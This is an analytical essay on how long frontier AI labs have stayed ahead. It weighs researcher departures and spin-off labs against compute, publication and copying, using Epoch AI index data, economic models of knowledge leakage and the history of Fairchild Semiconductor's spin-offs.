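# Researcher departures and spin-off labs as limits on AI leads

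## What a lead in AI is and how long leads have lasted

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and the company in front has seldom stayed there long. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had the strongest publicly available model for about a year. No model since has kept first place for much more than three months. A frontier lab is a company or institute whose best model is at or near the highest capability yet reached. A lab's lead is how far it is ahead of the next lab, in time or capability.

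One explanation for why leads end so soon is that researchers who know how the leading lab built its models leave to join a rival or found a spin-off lab, meaning one started by people who left an established lab. Another is that rivals would catch up regardless of whom they employed, given enough computing power, published research and copying. A lab might also be able to prevent its knowledge from spreading if it tried hard enough, in which case the short leads so far are a poor guide to how long later ones will last. Which of these is right matters for whether one developer or several will have the most advanced AI.

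Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, has the most useful record of who led and when. Its Epoch Capabilities Index gives each language model a single score. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. Former OpenAI staff had founded Anthropic, the lab that made Claude 3 Opus. (The count ends on 29 February 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name. Anthropic announced the model on 4 March, so GPT-4's lead lasted a few days longer.) OpenAI's o1 had the next longest lead, 98 days from December 2024, and the median for the models after GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

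These figures, published in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* in July 2026, are easy to misread. Seventeen models have led since GPT-4, and many of them replaced a model from the same lab. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on the finding, instead stated that the lead had changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it.

### How the index works

Any single test of AI models stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and different labs report results on different tests. The method behind the index, which researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gets round this by putting many tests, or benchmarks, on one scale. It borrows from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

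$$\text{expected score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its index score, and $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML has a slope of 0.08. A model that moves from 140 to 150 on the index should therefore rise from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI, but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

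A statistical fit estimates all three quantities at once from more than fifty benchmarks, which is possible because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap. The fit uses no information about release dates, labs or computing power, and it leaves out any model with fewer than four results in the informative middle range. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI noted that when the index began, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the software tasks that a model can finish half the time.

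Small differences at the top of the index are unreliable. Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's year in first place with 126.5 points against 126.2, but the 90 percent interval around GPT-4's score ran from 121 to 130. The count treats this tie as a change of leader. The group also refits the whole index as results come in, which can change who led in the past. In the July count, GPT-5.5 Pro was still 0.3 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. In data from 1 September, Claude Fable 5 was 0.8 points ahead, which retroactively put Anthropic in first place from 9 June. Labs can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which can inflate their scores on the index.

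### Time, capability and who holds first place

A lead in capability is the gap between two models at one moment. A lead in time is how long the next lab needs to reach the leader's current level. Converting the first into the second requires knowing the pace of progress, which has changed. According to Epoch AI, the record score rose by 6 points a year among ordinary language models, and has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first reasoning model to hold the record, o1-mini, scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That was a lead of thirteen months at the old pace, or less than six at the new one. The Chinese lab DeepSeek passed o1-mini's score after 130 days, by which time OpenAI had already released o1.

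Lags between groups of labs are measured in the same units. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. It also estimated that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trailed by four months, or 8 points, in 2026.

How long a lab stays in first place differs from how far ahead it is. A lab with a three-month lead could hold first place for years if it kept improving its models. Grouping the record-setting models in the September data by lab gives a rather different result from the seven-week median.

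| Lab in first place | From | Until | Days | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | 352 | GPT-4 |
| Anthropic | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 Apr 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 Sep 2024 | 31 Mar 2025 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google DeepMind | 31 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
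| OpenAI | 16 Apr 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google DeepMind | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 Dec 2025 | 9 Jun 2026 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 Jun 2026 | still first on 1 Sep 2026 | 84 or more | Claude Fable 5 |

First place passed from one lab to another nine times, about half the figure of 17, because much of the turnover at the top was OpenAI replacing its own models. OpenAI held first place for roughly four-fifths of the days between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, and twice kept it for more than six months. Any theory of leaks therefore has to explain why Anthropic and Google were always close enough to pass OpenAI when it paused, more than it has to explain the seven weeks.

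By November 2026 the record had moved between labs 12 times, according to Globaia, a site that charts the same index, and Claude Fable 5.2 held it with 174 points. The September trend line had projected about 168 points for mid-November, with 174 at the top of its 90 percent range, though refits make the comparison loose. In a separate index by Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second that month, and Google's new Gemini 4 Neon scored slightly higher than its Gemini 4 Carbon.

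The labs are even closer together when people judge their models. On the Arena website, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site converts these votes into ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, gives the ratings for March 2026 as 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI. Under the standard chess formula, a player rated $d$ points higher wins a share $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$ of games, so with a 22-point lead, Anthropic's model would be preferred to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which corresponds to 76 percent.

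I would be a mistake to read the 53 percent as near-equality in what the labs know how to do.

Arena voters reward answers they like, so two labs can score equally even if one is much better at research. That same month, OpenAI ranked fourth in the Arena but first on the capabilities index, where GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0. Stanford HAI also cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that providers can distort the Arena ranking by privately testing variants of a model.

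### What the rankings leave out

All these figures cover only models that labs have let outsiders test, which is their main weakness. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had another model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it withheld for months. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney use this case to argue that labs increasingly hold systems considerably ahead of anything the public can use. In the version that AI Frontiers published, they add that the gap could widen, because a company whose private model speeds up its own research has a strong reason to keep it private.

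A public ranking can overstate a lead, as one probably did in the spring of 2026. On 23 April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 5.8 points above the best released model from any rival, Claude Opus 4.7. At 14 points a year, that is a five-month lead. Anthropic closed it in 47 days. It had announced Claude Mythos Preview earlier in April, and selected partners were already using it to find software flaws before any public release. It is hard to tell from outside how Mythos Preview compared with GPT-5.5 Pro, but some of OpenAI's five-month lead probably reflected Anthropic's release schedule more than its ability.

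Even a released model's scores can understate what its developer has. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers could not score Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic did not release it to the public. They could test Claude Fable 5, but on about 8 percent of the tasks in one index, mostly science questions, it fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so the published score combines results from both models.

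The only good outside look at a lab's unreleased models came from METR, an independent evaluator that spent August to October 2026 at Anthropic with access to their scores. Globaia reports that METR found Anthropic's models had gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, on the company's own version of the index. If that pace holds, a 7-point lead, which equaled six months of progress in 2025, now equals three. No comparable figures exist for the other labs, so the labs' true order and the gaps between them remain uncertain. Public scores understate a lead when the leading lab has a stronger unreleased model, and can overstate it when a trailing lab has one.

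### What a lab knows and how rivals come to know it

A leading lab's advantage consists of money, chips, knowledge, and things that embody that knowledge. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished techniques or findings that make models better or cheaper to train, and they usually sit in internal documents. Tacit knowledge is what people have learned from experience but not written down, such as which experiments are worth running. A lab also has its training code, its training data, and the trained weights, which are the numbers that make up a finished model.

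Rivals can obtain what gives a lab its lead in several ways. The lab may publish a paper or a model, making it available to everyone. A rival may hire the lab's researchers, who bring their skills and what they remember. A group may leave together to found a spin-off lab, which starts with a working team's shared habits as well as its memories. Friends at different labs talk, and a remark that some approach worked can save the listener months of trying others. A competitor may use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of the stronger one. A spy or a disloyal employee may steal files, including the weights.

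A lab decides what to publish, but its private knowledge can also leak, meaning that it reaches rivals, lawfully or not, without the lab choosing to share it. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model the same day but may still have little idea how to train its successor. A researcher who changes jobs takes no weights but may know exactly what to try next. Departures could therefore matter out of proportion to the number of people who leave, and stronger computer security would do little to stop them.

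### Why the length of a lead matters

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others if it chose to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into debates about AI. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several developers or states hold comparably advanced AI. Short leads favour a multipolar outcome, since a lab whose rivals will catch up in a few weeks has little time to gain a lasting advantage.

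On the public record, nobody has come near a decisive advantage. At 14 points of progress a year, a seven-week lead is about 2 points, less than the uncertainty around most of the top scores. If AI systems took over most AI research and progress ran ten times as fast, the same seven weeks would be some 19 points, nearly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Hiring someone and putting their knowledge to use takes months, so a leak that kept the labs level in 2025 might then come too late to do so.

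## The view that departing researchers keep leads short

On this view, a lab loses its lead because departing employees take their knowledge with them. Dozens of employees soon understand any important method, rivals want the method more the further behind they are, and eventually one of those employees leaves.

In an internal memo that leaked in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, a Google engineer wrote that "Google researchers are leaving for other companies on a regular cadence", so Google could assume that "they know everything we know". The engineer thought it was especially pointless to keep methods from OpenAI, which kept hiring senior Google staff: "Until we stem that tide, secrecy is a moot point." Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, and Fortune (2023) identified the engineer as Luke Sernau.

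Sernau mainly predicted that open-source developers would overtake both companies, which they have not done. Sernau also described staff taking knowledge only from Google to OpenAI. That may help explain how OpenAI got ahead, but it gave Google no way of learning what OpenAI knew. Google did not take first place on the capabilities index until March 2025.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argued more generally that some force has "neutralized any runaway advantages a single lab might have had". Patel suggested that this force might be poaching, rumour or reverse engineering, but did not choose between them. Patel's evidence was that the top three labs trade places every month or so. That overstates the turnover, but OpenAI's rivals were never far behind, and hiring is one possible reason.

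### How a lead could undo itself

When a lab finds a much better way to train its models, it has to tell the people who run the training, so many people soon know the secret. Once the lab releases the resulting model, rivals can see that something worked, though not what. The further ahead the model is, the more a rival gains by finding out, and the more it will pay someone who knows. The rival can make offers to many people and needs only one to accept. After it has caught up, it has less reason to make them.

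If this view is right, leads are self-limiting, because a larger lead draws more bidding for the leader's staff. This is a stronger claim than saying that researchers often change jobs, since ordinary turnover would carry knowledge in every direction, including from trailing labs to the leader.

Suppose catching up six months is worth \$5 billion to a rival, and one hire supplies 2 percent of what it needs. The rival can then offer that person up to \$100 million. If fifty people at the leading lab hold the same knowledge, the leader must spend \$5 billion to match the offer for all of them. The rival has to pay only one of them, and if the leader matches an offer, the rival loses nothing and can try the next person. More generally, if catching up is worth $V$ and $n$ people all hold the same share $s$ of the knowledge, the rival pays at most $sV$ while the leader must pay $nsV$.

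Offers of this size do exist. Meta reportedly offered one researcher \$250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*). But that researcher had co-founded a start-up, and such an offer pays for talent and future ideas as well as anything learned at a previous employer, so we can infer little from it about the price of a secret.

Another problem with the example is that the second hire is worth less than the first. If all fifty people know the same things, the second adds nothing, so the rival stops at one and gains only 2 percent of six months, or less than four days. If they all know different things, the rival must hire all fifty to gain the full six months, which means paying \$5 billion too, so the leader is no longer at a disadvantage. If their knowledge overlaps at random, hiring all fifty yields about 64 percent of the six months. The argument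 works best when the lead comes from a single big idea that many people know and any one of them could explain, and much less well when it comes from many small improvements.

Another objection is that a researcher's knowledge may be useless without the team, in which case a lab gains little from its first hire and may gain more from its fifth. Research programmes do depend on trust, institutional knowledge and people who have worked together for a long time, as Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* noted in 2026. This is a good reason to doubt that one departing researcher can take a lab's lead with them.

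There is less reason to doubt that departing researchers can shorten a lead when they leave as a group. In Muendler and Rauch's model of employee spin-offs, colleagues learn who is good at what by working together, and founders use this knowledge to recruit the co-workers they most want. Technology companies can also hire an existing team. Sanders and Schneier describe billions of dollars spent on "reverse-acquihires", in which a company hires a start-up's star staff without acquiring the start-up.

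### Why a firm cannot simply own what it knows

The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the underlying argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). Arrow argued that information costs a lot to produce and very little to copy, so an owner who sells it to one buyer may create a competitor. Even if the owner keeps it, using it productively is "bound to reveal it, at least in part". Later writers on the subject quote his sentence: "Mobility of personnel among firms provides a way of spreading information." Arrow thought the law could only partly prevent information from spreading, because it is hard to define one item of information and tell it apart from similar ones.

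Arrow also pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay. A lab that wants to hire a rival's researcher has the same problem, because it has to guess what the candidate knows or find out in the interview. Apple is suing OpenAI over something like the latter. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

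All this is theory. Arrow had no data on how much information moves with people or how fast, and the chapter has only one sentence on mobility. The chapter establishes that information is likely to leak, but not that enough leaks to end a lead.

### Why doesn't the leader pay people to stay?

Pakes and Nitzan (1982), in *Optimum Contracts for Research Personnel*, opened with Arrow's sentence about mobility and reached a nearly opposite conclusion. In their model, a firm hires a scientist for a research project, and both know the result when the project ends. The scientist can then stay or take the result to a rival. Let $f$ be what the firm earns if it alone has the result, $\alpha$ the fraction of $f$ it loses if the scientist leaves, and $c$ the cost of setting up the rival. By leaving, the scientist gains $\alpha f - c$ and the firm loses $\alpha f$.

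The firm's loss is at least as large as the scientist's gain, so the firm can always afford to pay the scientist enough to stay. If $f$ is \$10 billion, $\alpha$ is 1 percent and $c$ is \$20 million, the scientist would gain \$80 million by leaving and the firm would lose \$100 million, so a promised bonus of \$80 million would satisfy both. Pakes and Nitzan show that the firm can provide this bonus through a stock option that lets a scientist who stays buy a fraction $\alpha$ of the firm at a price of $c$. The firm need not lose money on the option, because a scientist who expects it to be valuable will accept a lower starting wage. If the project has a one in twenty chance of success, the \$80 million bonus is worth \$4 million in advance.

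Pakes and Nitzan apply the same reasoning to several scientists who share the knowledge, which answers the invented example directly. The leader should promise all fifty scientists enough to stay and recover the money by lowering their starting pay. It can recover only so much, because pay can't fall below zero. Pakes and Nitzan found that a floor on wages can make research less profitable but does not, on its own, cause anyone to leave.

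Their main explanation for why scientists still leave is that other firms may be about to reach the same result. A scientist who starts a rival then takes some revenue from those firms as well as from the old employer. If that extra revenue exceeds the set-up cost, the scientist gains more by leaving than the employer loses, and the employer does better to let the scientist leave. In the example above, an extra \$50 million from other firms would raise the scientist's gain to \$130 million, while the employer would lose \$100 million. Departures are also likely when a project produces a second discovery that a separate firm could exploit better.

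The model implies that researchers may leave a leading lab *because* its rivals are already close. If so, finding many departures alongside short leads is weak evidence that the departures shortened the leads, as the turnover view claims. But the model assumes that scientists care only about money and that everyone agrees on what the research is worth, and the history of spin-offs gives reason to doubt both assumptions.

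### Spin-offs and disagreement

Klepper and Thompson (2009), in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs*, reviewed studies of employees who left to found a competitor in industries including cars, tires, semiconductors, disk drives and lasers. In many innovative industries, these spin-offs made up more than 20 percent of new entrants. Spin-offs did better than other start-ups, and those from better firms usually did best. One reason is that, as Ganco (2013) put it, a new venture inherits knowledge and strategies from its founders' earlier jobs.

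Better firms also produced more spin-offs, as the turnover view would predict. Better firms tend to be bigger and so have more people who could leave, but two studies of disk drive firms controlled for size and still found that those with better technology had more spin-offs. None of this research measured how long the parent firm stayed ahead afterwards, which is what matters for leads in AI.

Klepper and Thompson studied why the founders of prominent spin-offs had left their employers, and repeatedly found disagreements with management. Some founders had proposed a smaller car or a new kind of laser, and left to build it after management turned it down. Others left after a takeover, or after a new chief executive arrived from outside. Money played a part, but their main motive seems to have been to pursue an idea they believed in.

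Explaining this formally is harder than it looks. As they wrote in their earlier *Spinoff Entry in High-tech Industries* (2005), rational people who talk to each other should end up agreeing. Their solution was to suppose that one manager has better information than the rest and the others do not realise it. The firm's value is

$$v = A-(x-\theta)^2$$

where $x$ is the strategy it follows and $\theta$ is the best one, which nobody knows. The firm settles on a weighted average of its managers' opinions. A manager who believes the best strategy is $\theta_i$ thinks the firm is throwing away $(\theta_i-x)^2$, and leaves once this reaches $k$, the cost of starting a new firm. The better-informed manager gives more weight to private evidence than colleagues do, so the gap can grow even when everybody is honest.

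People leave a firm when they think it is making a mistake, and they leave sooner when starting a new one is cheap. This mechanism doesn't depend on a rival's offer or on the size of the firm's lead.

### Fairchild Semiconductor

The classic case is Fairchild Semiconductor. Eight people founded it in 1957 after falling out with management at Shockley, their previous employer. It co-invented the integrated circuit, which puts many electronic components on one chip, and became an industry leader alongside Texas Instruments. It then produced 24 spin-offs. Two of these, National and Intel, produced nine and six of their own. Klepper and Thompson list thirteen leading Silicon Valley spin-offs up to 1986, six of which came directly from Fairchild.

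| Spin-off | Year | Who left | Why | Money from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amelco | 1961 | A founder | Dispute over integrated circuits | Teledyne |
| Signetics | 1961 | Integrated-circuit researchers | Dispute over integrated circuits | Investment banks |
| National | 1967 | Head of production | Stock options, conflict with the parent company | National Semiconductor |
| Intel | 1968 | Founders | Management conflict, technical frustration | Venture capital |
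| AMD | 1969 | Head of marketing | Conflict with a chief executive hired from outside | Minimal capital |
| LSI Logic | 1980 | Chief executive | Conflict after a takeover | Venture capital |

The founders who left Fairchild took ideas that the company was failing to use. People usually describe them as taking its secrets, which is also true to some extent. Those who left in 1961 wanted to make integrated circuits when Gordon Moore, Fairchild's head of research, did not see the technology's full potential. Moore and Robert Noyce, who ran the company, left to found Intel seven years later, partly because Fairchild could not turn its research into products. A lab can lose first place to its former staff in this way even if it keeps its best secrets.

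The timing of spin-offs is also a problem for this view. Klepper and Thompson note that Fairchild was already in decline when most of its spin-offs appeared, as was Olds Motor Works, a leading early carmaker with seven spin-offs. This looks more like people leaving troubled firms than being drawn away by offers that a lead attracted. Some founders also take nothing new with them. In *Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology*, Thompson and Chen (2011) point to many spin-offs that continued with old technology their parents were dropping.

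### Why a leading AI lab may be exposed

AI researchers disagree about which technical approach will work, about safety, and about who should have the technology. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned over Google's military contracts, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Google disputes that people are leaving in large numbers or that low morale has hurt its models. Not every dispute ends in a resignation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that a rebellion by elite researchers was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside.

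Equity gives researchers less reason to stay at a large lab, because each owns a smaller share of it. Suppose a researcher owns 0.01% of a lab, and leaving would cost the lab \$1 billion. The researcher's share of that loss is \$100,000, which is tiny compared with the offers described above. Pakes and Nitzan proposed giving each key person a stake as large as the fraction of the firm's value they could take away, but a lab with hundreds of such people may not have enough equity to do this.

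Investors are keen to fund alumni of the big labs because these researchers know what works at scale and what those labs have stopped exploring, according to TechCentral.ie's *Top researchers leave tech giants to launch their own start-ups* (2026). One new company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised \$1.1 billion in seed funding, the first money a start-up takes from investors. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, investors are paying $k$ on the founders' behalf, so a smaller disagreement is enough to make a researcher leave. Axios reported that some researchers also worry that AI will soon do more of their work, which gives them a reason to sell their expertise now.

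However, much of this applies to any large lab, and leading labs have their own attractions. Some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies go public, and many care about access to computing power. In June 2026 Google lost two of its best-known researchers, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic were then at the top of the capabilities index. *As top talent leaves Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026) reported doubts about whether DeepMind could stay at the forefront. Moves like these take knowledge from a lab that is behind to labs that are ahead, so turnover would lengthen leads if most moves went that way.

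A large study of job changes suggests that AI hiring became more concentrated, but that the firms at the centre of it kept changing. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used a database of some 535 million employment records to map moves by AI workers between firms from 2010 to 2022. The top tenth of firms took 56 percent of the incoming workers in 2010 and 73 percent in 2022. In the United States, 73 percent of the most central tenth of firms in the network were still in that group a year later, compared with 91 percent in the network for other jobs.

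That fits a field in which leaders attract talent but cannot keep it. But it is weak evidence about frontier labs. The data end before GPT-4, the definition of AI worker is so broad that Walmart and JPMorgan Chase rank among the ten most central American firms, and a firm can be a hub for hiring without having the best model.

### What hired engineers bring with them

Economists use the term "learning by hiring" for the idea that a firm gains knowledge from the people it recruits. The original studies tested this idea with patents, which name their inventors and cite earlier patents, so researchers can see when an engineer changes firms and whose work the new employer then builds on. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) traced citations to important semiconductor patents and found that knowledge tended to stay within certain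 regions, above all Silicon Valley, where engineers who moved between firms helped to spread it.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, followed engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones to study when hiring transfers knowledge. The new employer was more likely to pick up the old employer's knowledge if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, if the engineer worked outside its core technology, and if it was less tied to its past practices. Frontier labs mostly hire from competitors that do nearly the same thing, and these results suggest that such hires bring the least learning. But the study measured learning through citations in patents, which are public documents, so it may miss the knowledge that matters here, such as an unpublished training method or a warning that some experiment is a waste of money.

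### How far semiconductors resemble frontier AI

The AI and semiconductor industries both grew up around a few firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, where engineers can change employer without moving house. California law does not enforce non-competes, which are contract terms that bar a former employee from working for a competitor for a set time. Both industries reward staff with shares and have had investors eager to back people leaving the leading firm. Pakes and Nitzan singled out semiconductors as the science-based industry where scientists had often broken away to set up rivals, and cited a history of the industry that described most firms as very tolerant of people moving between firms.

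AI spin-offs need far more capital to compete with their parents than chip start-ups did. AMD started with minimal capital and became one of the leading chip companies. Nobody can train a frontier model that way, so a group that leaves a leading lab with everything it knows still has to obtain the chips it needs. Chip start-ups could also succeed by making a product the parent had neglected, as Linear Technologies did with analog circuits after leaving National. Many AI spin-offs are doing the same. Recursive Intelligence builds tools for chip design and Periodic Labs works on automated laboratories, and either could prosper without threatening the lead of the lab its founders came from.

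New firms also form too slowly to end a particular AI lead, which lasts weeks or months. Fairchild's 24 spin-offs appeared over roughly three decades, fewer than one a year, and Intel came eleven years after Fairchild. If departures keep the labs close together, they must do so mainly through steady hiring among labs that already have the chips to use what they learn.

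## The view that compute, publication and copying close the gap

Leads might be just as short if no researcher ever changed jobs, because rivals with enough money can buy the same chips as the leader, read its papers, copy its released models and have the same ideas at about the same time. If that is enough to close a gap within months, departing researchers have little to do with why leads end.

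### Similar compute, similar models

A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. More compute generally makes a better model, and several companies can afford about as much as the leader. GPT-4 kept its lead for a year, but in the summer of 2024 four other companies released models that Epoch AI estimates took one to two times as much compute as GPT-4.

| Model | Lab | First released | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
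|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 128 |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 129 |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 130 |

The four newer models came out within eight weeks of each other, and their scores are just over two points apart. (The Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2 scores are for versions from later that year.) Meta published the weights of its model, which Epoch AI rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model. We'd expect such close results if compute were what mattered. But people from older labs had helped to found Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, so we'd also expect them on the turnover view.

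Compute explains less of what happened after reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's data from May 2026 put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month later, used about an eighth as much compute and scored 2.6 points higher. In December DeepSeek-V3.2 came within a point of Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of its compute. The figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and none of the three figures includes the experiments a lab runs before training its final model. Still, a lab that nearly matches a rival with a hundredth of the compute must have some other way of catching up.

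A lab that learns a technique also needs compute to use it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the gains from better algorithms depend on the size of the training run. Developers with the most compute gained efficiency by a factor of tens of thousands, while smaller ones gained at a rate closer to that of chip improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme version of this. Let $T$ be a lab's training compute and $A$ the quality of its algorithms. Researchers usually assume that capability is $A \cdot T$. In the extreme version, better algorithms stop helping once $A$ exceeds $T$, so capability is

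$$C = T\cdot\min(A,T)$$

If $A$ is 100, a lab with a $T$ of 100 has a capability of 10,000 either way. A lab with a $T$ of 10 would have 1,000 on the usual assumption but only 100 in the extreme case. In that case, a leaked secret would be of little use to a lab with few chips, and many spin-offs have few chips. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also suggests that labs may have found methods suited to huge training runs because they were planning such runs. If so, a lab with fewer chips could look for methods that suit smaller runs, and DeepSeek may have done this.

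### Looking for "secret sauce"

If a lab's advantage came from secrets, its models should beat others that used the same compute at the same time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such an advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

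$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta\log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is training compute, $\delta$ depends on the period when the model came out, $\nu$ depends on the company that made it, and $\varepsilon$ is particular to the model. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.789, which means that ten times the compute would raise a score of 50 percent to 69 percent. Dividing another term by $\beta$ gives the equivalent increase in compute, in powers of ten. The term for the last period is 0.692, and $10^{0.692/0.789}$ is about 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a model from the last. Mertens and colleagues call this gain between periods shared progress.

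The paper did find that some company-specific techniques made a difference. DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Differences between companies explained 14 to 34 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the models included (the paper's introduction gives 14 to 18 percent). But these techniques did more to reduce the compute that small models needed than to improve the best models. Efficiency also varied within companies. Among the main developers, after adjusting for which company made each model, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

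Compute mattered most at the frontier. The best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30 percent, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85 percent. That is a rise of 2.5 on the equation's scale. Extra compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company differences 0.3, while the model-specific term subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards. Mertens and colleagues concluded that no firm or country is likely to stay dominant without better access to compute.

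There are several reasons to be careful with this finding. The comparison starts from Llama 2 70B, although GPT-4 was already out and scored 13 points higher on Epoch AI's index, so it overstates how fast compute grew at the frontier. The figure for GPT-4.5's compute is an outside estimate, and is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Compute was still the largest factor when Mertens and colleagues dropped such estimates. But they also left out reasoning models, which have held the record since September 2024, and when they added ten of them, progress at the frontier depended less on scale.

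A bigger problem is that explaining why GPT-4.5 beat a model from 2023 doesn't explain why OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic at a given moment. The company terms should help with that, but they are too uncertain for the leading labs. OpenAI's estimated efficiency is about ten times that of a small developer, with a 95 percent range from roughly 0.2 to more than 500 times. The equation also can't distinguish publication from leaks. If a researcher left OpenAI and every rival soon learned a secret as a result, it would count the gain as shared progress.

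### Papers, products and parallel discovery

Much of what a lab needs to know is public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind later published formulas for how performance improves with compute. Labs such as Google DeepMind now publish less, but rivals that have seen a released model can spend money on matching it with much less risk of waste.

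In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which one lab makes an advance and the others reverse-engineer it and catch up. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model from each. Open-weight models matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, well over a year after its release. They matched o1 in 8.5 months and Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the time to catch up has halved with each era.

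Three cases are weak evidence of a trend. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the paper's tests, so the halving is less clear. Cloutier and colleagues also have better evidence that rivals caught up than of how they did it. Rivals may have learned some of the methods from the other lab's former employees rather than by reverse engineering.

They do offer one good example of several labs pursuing the same idea. Before OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it had published research on rewarding a model for individual steps of reasoning. It had also hired Noam Brown, known for building poker programs that search ahead before they act. Both were public signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning, so rivals could learn something from whom OpenAI hired as well as from whom it lost. By the middle of 2024 every major lab was publishing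 research on letting models compute for longer before they answer. They had the general idea before o1, and o1 proved that it was worth pursuing. (These papers do not prove that each lab had the idea independently, since people in the field talk to each other.)

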